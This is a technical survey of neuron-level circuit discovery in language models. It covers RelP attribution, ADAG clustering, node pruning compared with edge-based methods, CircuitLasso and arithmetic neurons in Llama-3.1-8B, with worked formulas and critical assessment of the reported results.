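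(v(x) − v(x′)) · (1/n) Σ ∂m/∂v, measured at v(x′) + (i/n)(v(x) − v(x′)) for i = 1, ..., n

With n = 10, this takes ten backward passes. It still needed somewhat more neurons than SAE features for the same faithfulness. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which Jafari and colleagues developed at about the same time, and the gap closed. RelP needs one backward pass:

RelP score = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v, with the gradient taken in a simplified model

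If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the original sentence and 0.5 on the changed one, and the gradient is 0.3, its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45. The simplified model produces exactly the same output as the real one, but its backward pass treats some quantities as constants.

| Operation | Ordinary formula | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x divided by a measure of the vector's size | The measure of size |
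| SiLU, the MLP's nonlinear function | x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1 | σ(x) |
| Attention | Weighted sum of information from earlier positions | The attention weights |

For example, SiLU reaches its lowest value, −0.28, at x = −1.28, so its ordinary gradient there is 0. A score based on that gradient would also be 0, even though setting x to 0 would change the output by 0.28. RelP holds σ(x) fixed at 0.218 and gets −1.28 × 0.218 = −0.28, the full difference.

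RelP also needs a correction for gated MLPs, in which each neuron is the product of two terms. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3x · 2x · 0.5 = 3x², where 0.5 is the frozen part. At x = 1 the activation is 3 but the gradient is 6, so multiplying input by gradient gives 6, twice the activation. RelP halves the gradient at each such product. This "half rule" keeps the total attribution the same from layer to layer.

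That property ensures that the scores add up, but not that each score equals the effect of ablating that neuron. RelP also misses effects that work by changing the attention weights, because it holds those weights constant. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads matter because they change where the name movers attend. A neuron that worked only in this way would get a RelP score of 0.

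### What 200 neurons can do

With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four tasks. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so a six-token sentence has about 2.75 million units, and the circuit uses less than 0.01% of them. They evaluated the circuits by ablation in the real model, so errors in the simplified gradient could lead to a worse circuit but could not inflate its scores.

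Neurons also gave much smaller circuits than the MLP's output coordinates when Arora and colleagues used only the original sentences, without paired counterparts, and measured each activation from 0. This version is more widely useful because many behaviours have no natural counterpart sentence.

They also read automatic descriptions of the neurons in a 500-unit circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries" and "near", they mostly found middle-layer neurons related to whether a noun is singular or plural. At "cars", just before the verb, they found neurons in the last layers related to the verb's form. This is the order in which the model would need the information.

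The size of the result calls for caution because the ablations covered only the MLP neurons and left the attention heads working normally. The 200 neurons are the MLP part of an explanation, just as Wang and colleagues' 26 heads are the attention part of theirs. The heads must carry the subject's number to the verb's position, and the neuron circuit does not explain how.

Agreement is also an unusually favourable task for scoring neurons one at a time. The paired sentences differ in only one word, and in GPT-2 small, the interactions that can distort these scores were small on such pairs. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers more varied tasks but uses whole heads and MLP blocks rather than single neurons. On that benchmark, RelP's average CMD for the Llama model only tied with that of ordinary edge attribution patching, at 0.08.

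### Testing the edges

A circuit also includes the connections between neurons. Arora and colleagues kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gives up to about 500,000 possible edges per example, and scored each edge by how much of the output passes through it:

flow = (source's contribution to the target ÷ target's activation) × target's RelP score

If a source contributes 2 of a target's activation of 5, and the target's score is 1.0, the flow is 0.4. Two versions of the contribution were tried: a total version, which includes routes through neurons in the layers between the source and the target, and a direct version, which excludes them.

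The direct version worked best and also beat integrated gradients. It reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. Arora and colleagues describe this as 10% of the candidates, though it would be 20% of 500,000. A circuit with that many edges is far less compact than a list of 200 neurons.

It is also weaker evidence about the edges than it appears. After cutting the low-scoring edges, Arora and colleagues removed any neuron that had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, and then ablated the removed neurons as before. This tests whether the edge scores keep the right neurons, but it does not test each connection by overwriting what one neuron sends to another, as ACDC does for heads and blocks.

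### From Dallas to Austin

To see whether people could interpret a neuron circuit, Arora and colleagues returned to the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering it takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They used the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and 50 questions of this form.

1. They added up the logits of the five most probable next tokens and used RelP to score every neuron's contribution to that total.
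2. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total, after excluding 12 neurons by hand. For the Dallas question, this left 257.
3. They looked up each neuron's description in a set that Choi and colleagues (2024) had generated automatically for every MLP neuron in the model.
4. They picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six clusters.
5. They multiplied each cluster's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 and checked whether the answer changed as expected.

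| Cluster | Neurons | Some of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Primarily Houston; various Texas locations |
| Texas | 2 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | All mention capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

Steering five of the six clusters changed the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the clusters' supposed roles. Suppressing the Texas cluster, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Steering the "state" cluster did not change the top answer.

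One neuron in the "say a capital" cluster, number 8079 in layer 23, had a strong effect on its own. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2, and could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of the 50 questions.

The six clusters match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoder features in a different model. The match, which Arora and colleagues call striking, results partly from how they chose the neurons. They knew the earlier categories and kept fewer than a tenth of the neurons, choosing those with meaningful descriptions. The steering is better evidence, since the model's response did not depend on the labels. But factors as extreme as −4 can push neurons outside their normal range, so steering shows more clearly what the neurons can do to the answer than what they ordinarily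 do.

The method scores single neurons, but the analysis still ended with groups of them because 257 neurons were too many for a person to follow. Arora and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for a principled way to cluster neurons.

### Clustering and describing neurons automatically

In a follow-up paper, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the same team automated the last steps with a system of the same name. ADAG gives each neuron in the circuit two profiles on each prompt. The input profile records how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile records how much the neuron contributed to each of the likely next tokens. ADAG groups neurons together if both their profiles are similar.

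To combine the two similarities, ADAG sets negative values to 0 and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 · input · output / (input + output)

If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, their combined similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If they respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, their combined similarity is 0. Opposing neurons in the same cluster would cancel much of each other's effect when the cluster is steered. ADAG averages the similarities over the prompts on which both neurons appear, and a standard algorithm then divides the neurons into clusters.

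On the state-capital questions with 64 clusters, ADAG put almost no pairs of fully opposing neurons in the same cluster, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a common clustering method. Its clusters were also more even in size. However, they were not sharply separated, with a silhouette score of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. A person also still had to choose the number of clusters.

Language models then write several candidate descriptions of each cluster. Another model predicts the cluster's profiles from each description, and ADAG keeps the description that gives the best predictions. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight clusters that people had assembled. They scored the descriptions by the correlation between predicted and actual profiles.

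| | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input profile | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Output profile | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison somewhat favours the language model because its best of 20 attempts was selected using the same kind of prediction that produced the final score.

ADAG then processed the Dallas question without human help. The intact model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a cluster labelled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The system found a cluster that suppressed southern capitals, and removing it raised "Austin" to 98.4%. Similar interventions on another set of prompts changed how often the model gave harmful medical advice.

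Most of the other clusters could be removed one at a time with little effect on the top answers. These clusters may contribute little, or others may make up for their loss. Ablating one cluster at a time cannot distinguish these possibilities, for the same reason that ablating one head at a time cannot.

### Are neurons more faithful than learned features?

Arora and colleagues argue that neurons are more faithful than SAE features because neurons are part of the original model, whereas an SAE only approximates it. The SAE's error term can affect the output but has no interpretation. On the agreement benchmark, an SAE circuit could include the error term as a unit if its score was high enough. An SAE can also split one concept into several features, or learn a feature that misses cases a more specific feature covers.

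The approximation can make a model much worse at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream made it predict text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit of SAE features needs autoencoders at several layers, which could increase the loss further. Neel Nanda agreed with the main point but replied that it is hard to convert the loss to compute reliably.

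The argument holds for the units, since reading a neuron's activation involves no approximation, but the rest of the method does approximate. RelP simplifies the model's gradients, the graph leaves out how attention weights are computed, and automatic descriptions only partly predict when a neuron is active. Labeling a neuron "Houston" and putting it in a cluster called "Dallas" also loses some accuracy, though at a later stage than using an autoencoder does.

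The benchmark evidence is also narrower than the claim. It shows that neurons match SAE features on four grammatical tasks, using autoencoders that other groups had trained. The comparison with cross-layer transcoders uses case studies in different models, so it cannot show which method gives the more accurate circuit.

### Goodfire's case for neurons

Goodfire argued in late 2026 that most neurons are understandable units in general, not just on selected tasks. Cammarata argues that the field misread its original evidence for superposition. He attributes the confusing neurons in image models to flaws in an old architecture and to weak tools for studying neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data, he found 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

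For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Based on preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. Some responses that seem unrelated have a common history. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

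The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its MLP blocks into smaller networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

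Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. Another model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would be active in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is easier than distinguishing passages on similar subjects. A harder test was to predict activations token by token from the descriptions. Substituting these predictions for a neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.

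In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions by examining neurons' outputs. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention "John", which supports ADAG's use of output profiles.

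The results on facts bear on the older dispute about knowledge neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so the idea that a few neurons store a fact seems too simple. But the neurons involved generally represented related concepts, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

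### How many neurons a token needs

A model can have understandable neurons and still use too many of them for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's ablation on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in prediction error and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
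|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total grew 36-fold.

Goodfire's figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left the model's one always-active expert intact. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, up from 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens.

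These numbers are compatible with the 200-neuron circuit for agreement. Preserving a model's predictions on ordinary text requires all the information it uses to predict the next token, while the agreement score depends only on the difference between two verb forms. Small neuron circuits therefore seem to depend on choosing a narrow behaviour.

### Choosing neurons together

RelP scores each neuron in the intact model and then selects the highest-scoring ones, so it cannot adjust a neuron's score according to which others are in the set. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, not MLP neurons. Their goal was also different: they wanted to make a model perform a task, such as translating a word, without examples in the prompt.

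1. For each coordinate, they computed its average activation when the prompt contained ten worked examples, minus its average when it contained none.
2. They multiplied this difference by a gradient similar to RelP's, to estimate how much adding it would help when the prompt has no examples.
3. They chose the n coordinates with the largest estimates.
4. They changed the set and the strength of each intervention step by step, recalculating the gradients each time with the current interventions in place.

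The table gives the accuracy with n = 64, which is less than 0.1% of the coordinates. Each range covers the averages for three models on two types of task.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.01–0.28 |
| Steps 1 to 3, with one strength for the whole set | 0.53–0.74 |
| All four steps | 0.86–0.98 |

Part of the problem with stopping at step 3 is that some of the 16 coordinates with the largest estimated benefit for translating English into French individually lowered the logit of the right word. When Ernst and colleagues changed two coordinates together, they got the best result by using a different strength for each. The improvement from step 4 could therefore have several sources, including better estimates for single coordinates, separate strengths, and interactions within the set, and the table does not distinguish between them.

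If this experiment succeeds, the set is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but the model may use other coordinates when it does the task normally. Some coordinates are also not specific to the target concept. When Ernst and colleagues steered a Gemma 2 model towards 150 concepts with 256 coordinates each, 81 coordinates appeared in more than 80% of the sets. So between a quarter and a third of a typical set seems to help with steering in general.

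## Searching heads, blocks and neurons in one run

Studies of heads and studies of neurons have mostly used different tasks and scores, so comparing their results does not show the effect of unit size. Haider and colleagues made a more direct comparison. Their method, first released in December 2025, searches blocks, heads and single coordinates together, so one training run can drop a whole MLP block or only some of its neurons.

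### Nested masks

The method gives every unit a mask, a number between 0 and 1. GPT-2 small has about 55,000 of them, at six levels:

| Level | Masks in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Attention blocks | 12 |
| MLP blocks | 12 |
| Attention heads | 144 |
| Coordinates of the attention blocks | 9,216 |
| Hidden coordinates of the MLP blocks | 36,864 |
| Output coordinates of the MLP blocks | 9,216 |

Haider and colleagues call everything in the last three rows a neuron, but only the hidden coordinates are neurons in the strict sense.

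The search runs the clean and the corrupted sentence side by side, and each unit passes on a mixture of its two values:

output = m × clean value + (1 − m) × corrupted value

If a neuron's value is 2.0 on the clean sentence and 0.5 on the corrupted one, a mask of 0.7 gives 1.4 + 0.15 = 1.55. Training works as in Edge Pruning, including the random noise in the masks. The loss is:

loss = (1 − λ) × [KL divergence from the full model + max(0, margin − logit difference)] + λ × size

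The KL term keeps the circuit's predictions close to the full model's over the whole vocabulary. The margin term adds a penalty when the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's by less than a set margin. With a margin of 3, a logit difference of 2 adds a penalty of 1, and a difference of 4 adds none. The size term sums the masks' probabilities of being above 0. Haider and colleagues scale it separately at each level, so that the 36,864 neurons do not outweigh the 12 MLP blocks. A higher λ produces a smaller circuit, and they used values between 0.7 and 0.95.

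After training, a unit stays in the circuit if its mask is more likely than not to be above 0. Removing a parent also removes its children. When an MLP block's mask is 0, the block passes on its corrupted output whatever its neurons do, so counting those neurons as part of the circuit would be misleading.

### DiscoGP and the difference between weights and neurons

The closest earlier attempt to look inside the blocks is DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*. It learns masks for the edges between heads and blocks and for the individual weights inside them. It replaces whatever it removes with zero, because Yu and colleagues want a circuit, which they call a sheaf, that can do the task with the rest of the model switched off. The loss rewards accuracy and small size, and it also pushes the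 rest of the model towards chance performance when the sheaf is removed.

On the indirect-object task, the circuit DiscoGP found reached 100% accuracy with 1.79% of the model's weights and 2.03% of its edges. The rest of the model scored 49.2%, close to chance.

A search that keeps few weights can still keep many neurons. Each hidden neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 incoming weights and drops out only if the search removes all of them. If the search keeps 1.79% of the weights, spread evenly, each neuron still has about 14.

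### Results on GPT-2 small

Haider and colleagues compared their method with DiscoGP, Edge Pruning and edge attribution patching (EAP) on three tasks. In the pronoun task, the model should continue "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" rather than "she". Accuracy is the share of test sentences on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one.

| Task | Method | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | MLP neurons removed | KL divergence | Accuracy |
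|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Node pruning (Haider and colleagues) | 76.4% | 50.0% | 73.6% | 0.466 | 95.8% |
| | Edge Pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.169 | 95.2% |
| | EAP | 19.4% | 0% | 0% | 2.447 | 0% |
| | DiscoGP | 59.0% | 0% | 0% | 6.687 | 93.1% |
| Gendered pronouns | Node pruning | 77.8% | 75.0% | 91.1% | 0.337 | 98.4% |
| | Edge Pruning | 72.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.070 | 98.8% |
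| | EAP | 26.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.148 | 90.3% |
| | DiscoGP | 13.9% | 0% | 0% | 5.090 | 95.2% |
| Greater-than | Node pruning | 93.8% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 0.048 | 99.2% |
| | Edge Pruning | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.044 | 97.0% |
| | EAP | 21.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.086 | 97.1% |
| | DiscoGP | 70.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 2.812 | 61.5% |

Edge Pruning is the most informative comparison. EAP's 0% accuracy on indirect objects is worse than guessing. Yu and colleagues measured 58.3% for EAP circuits, although they ablated with zeros. DiscoGP's high divergence partly reflects a different goal. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, an earlier version of the DiscoGP paper, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) measured divergence only over the possible answers. They argued that a circuit for one task need not preserve the model's other predictions.

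The circuits also differ in which components they include. The pronoun circuit keeps MLP blocks only in layers 0, 3 and 7, while the greater-than circuit has only nine heads and no components in layers 2 to 5.

### Do coarse circuits keep neurons they do not need?

Haider and colleagues conclude that many neurons in coarse circuits are unnecessary. The zeros in the table are weak evidence for this, because Edge Pruning cuts connections between whole heads and blocks and cannot remove individual neurons. Haider and colleagues count a block as removed only if it is isolated from the rest of the circuit; otherwise they count all its neurons as kept. A block with one remaining route to the output therefore counts as 3,072 kept neurons.

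Their layer-by-layer counts are better evidence, because they separate the neurons that the search removed along with a whole block from those it removed inside the blocks it kept.

| Task | MLP blocks kept | Neurons removed with whole blocks | Neurons removed inside kept blocks | Share of the kept blocks' neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 6 | 18,432 | 8,697 | 47% |
| Gendered pronouns | 3 | 27,648 | 5,925 | 64% |
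| Greater-than | 6 | 18,432 | 15,066 | 82% |

On the indirect-object task, about two thirds of the removed neurons were in blocks that the search removed entirely, and a search over blocks could also have found these. But the search also removed about half the neurons in the blocks it kept, and more than half on the other two tasks. The result is less impressive for the blocks' output coordinates, because the search removed only about 20% of them inside the kept blocks. The paper's headline figure of 59.8% more neurons removed "in the least favorable setting" comes from these coordinates.

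Some of the neurons the search removes may also still be necessary for the task. A removed neuron still passes on its value from the corrupted sentence, so if that value is the same on both sentences, removing the neuron changes nothing, even if the model depends on the value. In the indirect-object task, Yu and colleagues found that what an edge carried on the clean and corrupted sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. With a completely different sentence, the similarity was 0.597. The small difference between the clean and corrupted sentences can still contain everything that distinguishes the two answers, so the search shows only that the removed neurons do not need to carry that difference.

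Haider and colleagues avoid zeros because using them might lead the search to a substitute for the model's usual circuit. They argue that corrupted values make this less likely by actively pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

Even so, the intact model may use units that the circuit leaves out. The indirect-object circuit has no attention heads in layers 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 11, so it omits eight of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified. One of the eight, S-inhibition head 8.6, ranked first of all 144 heads in the single-head noising test with three unrelated names. The search may have kept only some of several redundant heads, or its corrupted sentences may not have changed the missing heads much.

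In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran DiscoGP's edge search twice on the indirect-object task, penalising the second run for reusing edges from the first. Both circuits had 100% accuracy with everything else set to zero, but they shared only 96 of their combined 2,351 edges. Haider and colleagues found consistent circuits from five random starting points in Llama-3.2-1B, which suggests that their search is stable. However, they did not penalise overlap, so their result does not rule out other circuits that work equally well.

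### Size and divergence

The smaller circuits are also less faithful to the full model's predictions on two of the three tasks. Their KL divergence is almost three times that of Edge Pruning's circuits on indirect objects and almost five times on pronouns. On greater-than, the KL divergence is nearly the same for both methods, although the node-pruning circuit is much smaller there too.

The margin term may explain part of the gap, because it rewards a clear lead for the right answer even when the full model has none. On indirect objects, the circuit's average logit difference was 5.01, compared with 3.62 for Edge Pruning and the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured for the intact model on similar sentences. Some of the divergence could therefore come from the circuit being too confident rather than lacking neurons. Training with only the KL and size terms would help distinguish these explanations.

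The method also does not identify which of the remaining units pass information to each other. If every surviving unit connects to every later one, the indirect-object circuit leaves out 93.7% of the model's edges between heads and blocks, the lowest figure of the four methods. The greater-than circuit leaves out 99.2%, the highest. Haider and colleagues also pruned edges after the node search, which raised the figure from 93.4% to 97.1% in a separate indirect-object run. That is above Edge Pruning's 94.8% but below DiscoGP's 98.5%.

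### Larger models

Haider and colleagues ran only their own method on the Llama models, because they considered the others too expensive.

| Task | Model | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | MLP neurons removed | MLP neurons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Llama-3.2-1B | 88.7% | 25.0% | 82.3% | 23,000 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 91.0% | 28.1% | 79.6% | 94,000 |
| Gendered pronouns | Llama-3.2-1B | 93.8% | 37.5% | 80.7% | 25,000 |
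| | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.5% | 40.6% | 80.9% | 88,000 |

They suggest that larger models contain more redundancy. The figures for heads and blocks fit this, but the share of neurons removed hardly changes, and the larger model's circuits contain about four times as many neurons.

A circuit of 94,000 neurons is also far larger than the 200 or so neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for subject–verb agreement in the same model. The tasks differ, and Haider and colleagues set a stricter requirement, because they also removed heads and tried to preserve the whole output distribution. Their circuits are closer in size to the tens of thousands of neurons per token that inneratom-ai found models need for ordinary text.

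In GPT-2 XL, the greater-than circuit keeps attention in only four of the 48 layers, but the head masks removed none of the 25 heads in each of those layers. In GPT-2 small, they removed most of the heads in the surviving blocks. Whether the method finds a small circuit at the level of blocks, heads or neurons may therefore depend partly on how the training run goes.

### What smaller units cost

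The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of units. Pairing every neuron in GPT-2 small with every neuron in a later layer gives 623 million edges, compared with 32,491 between heads and blocks. Llama-3.1-8B has about 102 billion edges between neurons. At four bytes each, the mask values alone would take up 2.5 gigabytes for GPT-2 small and 408 gigabytes for the Llama model. Masking neurons instead of edges requires only 36,864 values for GPT-2 small and 458,752 for the Llama model.

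Edge masks also need more working memory. Each receiving component gets its own mixture of all the earlier outputs, so the search must store those outputs separately instead of keeping only their running total. A node mask produces one mixed output that all later components share. Haider and colleagues measured these costs on GPT-2 small:

| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Node pruning | 5.8 minutes | 6.3 GB |
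| EAP | 21 seconds | 72.8 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 33.4 GB |
| DiscoGP | 49 minutes | 17.6 GB |

The memory figure for EAP is a poor measure of the method itself, because the implementation loaded the whole dataset as a single batch, and smaller batches would need less memory. The comparison with Edge Pruning is more meaningful. Node pruning was about eight times faster than Edge Pruning and used a fifth of the memory, while searching much smaller units. Combining methods can also save time. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* describes a search that uses attribution to discard unpromising edges before Edge Pruning starts, which made it 46% faster than the baselines.

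### Regression instead of intervention

CircuitLasso, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, estimates connections without changing any activations. It records the model's activations on many sentences and then uses linear regression to predict each coordinate from all the coordinates at earlier points in the model:

minimise ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ Σ|A|

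X contains the activations, with one row per coordinate and one column per sentence. The entry of A in row i and column j is the weight of coordinate i in predicting coordinate j, and Yin and colleagues fix it at 0 unless j comes later in the model than i. The second term, the lasso penalty, sets small weights to exactly 0. When the predictors are uncorrelated and on the same scale, it moves every weight towards 0 by the same amount, stopping at 0, so a reduction of 0.1 turns a weight of 0.9 into 0.8 and a weight of 0.05 into 0. The connections with nonzero weights form the circuit.

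For M sentences and L places in the model with d coordinates each, the cost of the regression grows as

M · L(L − 1) · d² / (2√ε)

where ε is the error allowed in the solution. This is still quadratic in the number of coordinates. The saving is that the method runs the model only once per sentence and needs no gradients through it. EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients version of EAP, needs further passes whose cost rises with the length of the text. CircuitLasso therefore has the advantage on long prompts and when the researcher chooses few places to measure. With the attention and MLP outputs of all 12 layers of GPT-2 small and ε = 0.0001, the formulas favour CircuitLasso above about 32 tokens. The true threshold is probably lower, because Yin and colleagues count only one backward pass for EAP-IG, which normally uses several.

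CircuitLasso was tested on InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits, and on an indirect-object circuit. It took an average of 16.3 seconds per case, compared with 49.1 for EAP-IG. Its circuits had an average of 3.16 missing or spurious edges, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG.

CircuitLasso and EAP-IG perform similarly, but neither is very accurate. The correct circuits in the 16 synthetic cases have an average of 3.3 edges, so returning no edges would give 3.3 errors. CircuitLasso averaged about 2.35 errors and EAP-IG about 2.19. CircuitLasso found 40% of the correct edges on average and none in four cases, while EAP-IG found 49% on average. Each circuit has only two to eight edges, so the benchmark is also weak evidence of how well CircuitLasso would recover connections among thousands of neurons. The "neurons" in these experiments are coordinates of attention and MLP outputs,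 not hidden MLP neurons.

The regression uses no interventions, so it cannot separate causes from correlations. Two coordinates may be related because one influences the other, or because both depend on the same earlier signal. Yin and colleagues therefore warn against reading the weights as causal effects. When they applied the method to SAE features in GPT-2 small, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". They consider this link spurious and attribute it to hunger and "-self" words appearing together in sentences such as "He said that himself was hungry."

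Such errors are more likely in the SAE experiment because it has 32,768 features per layer but only 8,551 sentences, so many different sets of weights could fit the data. Yin and colleagues also average each feature over all the tokens in a sentence, which discards information about position. In the indirect-object circuit, the position of the repeated name mattered more than the name itself.

They checked the selected features by ablating them in the model, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from an intervention-based method by Marks and colleagues. Their test of individual edges is weaker. It sets a weight to 0 in the regression and recalculates the regression's prediction, so it does not show how cutting that connection would affect the language model.

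## Groups of neurons that recur across prompts

Most of the circuit studies described so far started from a task the researchers chose. Arora and colleagues, for example, picked subject–verb agreement and then looked for the neurons responsible for it. Shilov and colleagues instead first searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that matter together on many prompts, then asked what each group does. Work on arithmetic gave one reason to expect such groups, since it found that a few neurons in the same model do the same job in several tasks.

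### The 28 addition neurons

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" It found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The model uses this ordinary addition even though it represents the months as points on a circle and could answer by moving six steps around it.

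Feucht and colleagues located the addition with distributed alignment search, which trains a few directions in the residual stream to carry one quantity, such as the starting month. If the directions are right, patching only them from one question into another should change only that quantity. For example, patching the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December". In the calendar tasks, this worked at the last token for both inputs just before the MLP block of layer 18, and for the answer just after it, so that block seems to do the addition. When they patched the result of a months question into an addition prompt, the model gave the sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month.

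The model represents the sum on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The position on each circle gives the sum's remainder after division by the period. The team's plain-language summary, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, uses the example of 6 + 8, whose sum, 14, is at 0 on the circle of period 2 and at 4 on the circles of periods 5 and 10. The small circles help separate neighbouring numbers, which lie close together on the large ones. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed the two neurons that write to the circle of period 2, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers on either side of it.

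To find the neurons involved, they measured how much of each neuron's output lies within the directions that carry the sum:

overlap = ‖Rd‖ / ‖d‖

Here d is the neuron's output weights and R projects them onto those directions, so an overlap of 1 means the neuron writes only in those directions. Of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18, 28 had an overlap above 0.4, a threshold that Feucht and colleagues set by eye. They used the same method to find neurons for months, weekdays and hours. The 28 included all the neurons for months and weekdays, and 25 of the 26 for hours. The table gives the model's accuracy under zero ablation.

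| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in the layer's MLP | The 28 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 81% | 51% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 92% | 90% | 41% |

When only the 28 neurons remained, most of the new errors in addition came from pairs of large numbers, so the threshold probably left out some neurons for the longer periods. The result also depends on the wording. On a question about the time of a flight, the intact model scored 39%, compared with 23% with the 28 zeroed and 20% with only the 28 kept, so the 28 did no better there than the rest of the block. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model.

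### Finding groups without naming a task

Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts, half of them from educational web pages and a quarter each from Wikipedia and mathematical web pages. They added about 470,000 prompts aimed at particular behaviours, such as writing code or answering quiz questions. On each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last token:

score = |h · ∂ log p / ∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top next token. The score estimates how much log p would change if the neuron's activation were 0. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of layers 0 to 29, or 150 neurons per prompt. They left out the last two layers because the scores there seemed to be spread over more neurons.

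They checked the score against the addition neurons. For each of the four tasks, they averaged each neuron's score over 256 prompts and took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18.

| Task | Neurons found by Feucht and colleagues | Of these, in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Hours | 26 | 20 (77%) |
| Months | 16 | 13 (81%) |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 (93%) |

Forty neurons picked at random would include fewer than one of the 28 on average, so the score does identify relevant neurons. But the check was easier than the search, which keeps five neurons per layer instead of 40 and has no information about which prompts involve the same task.

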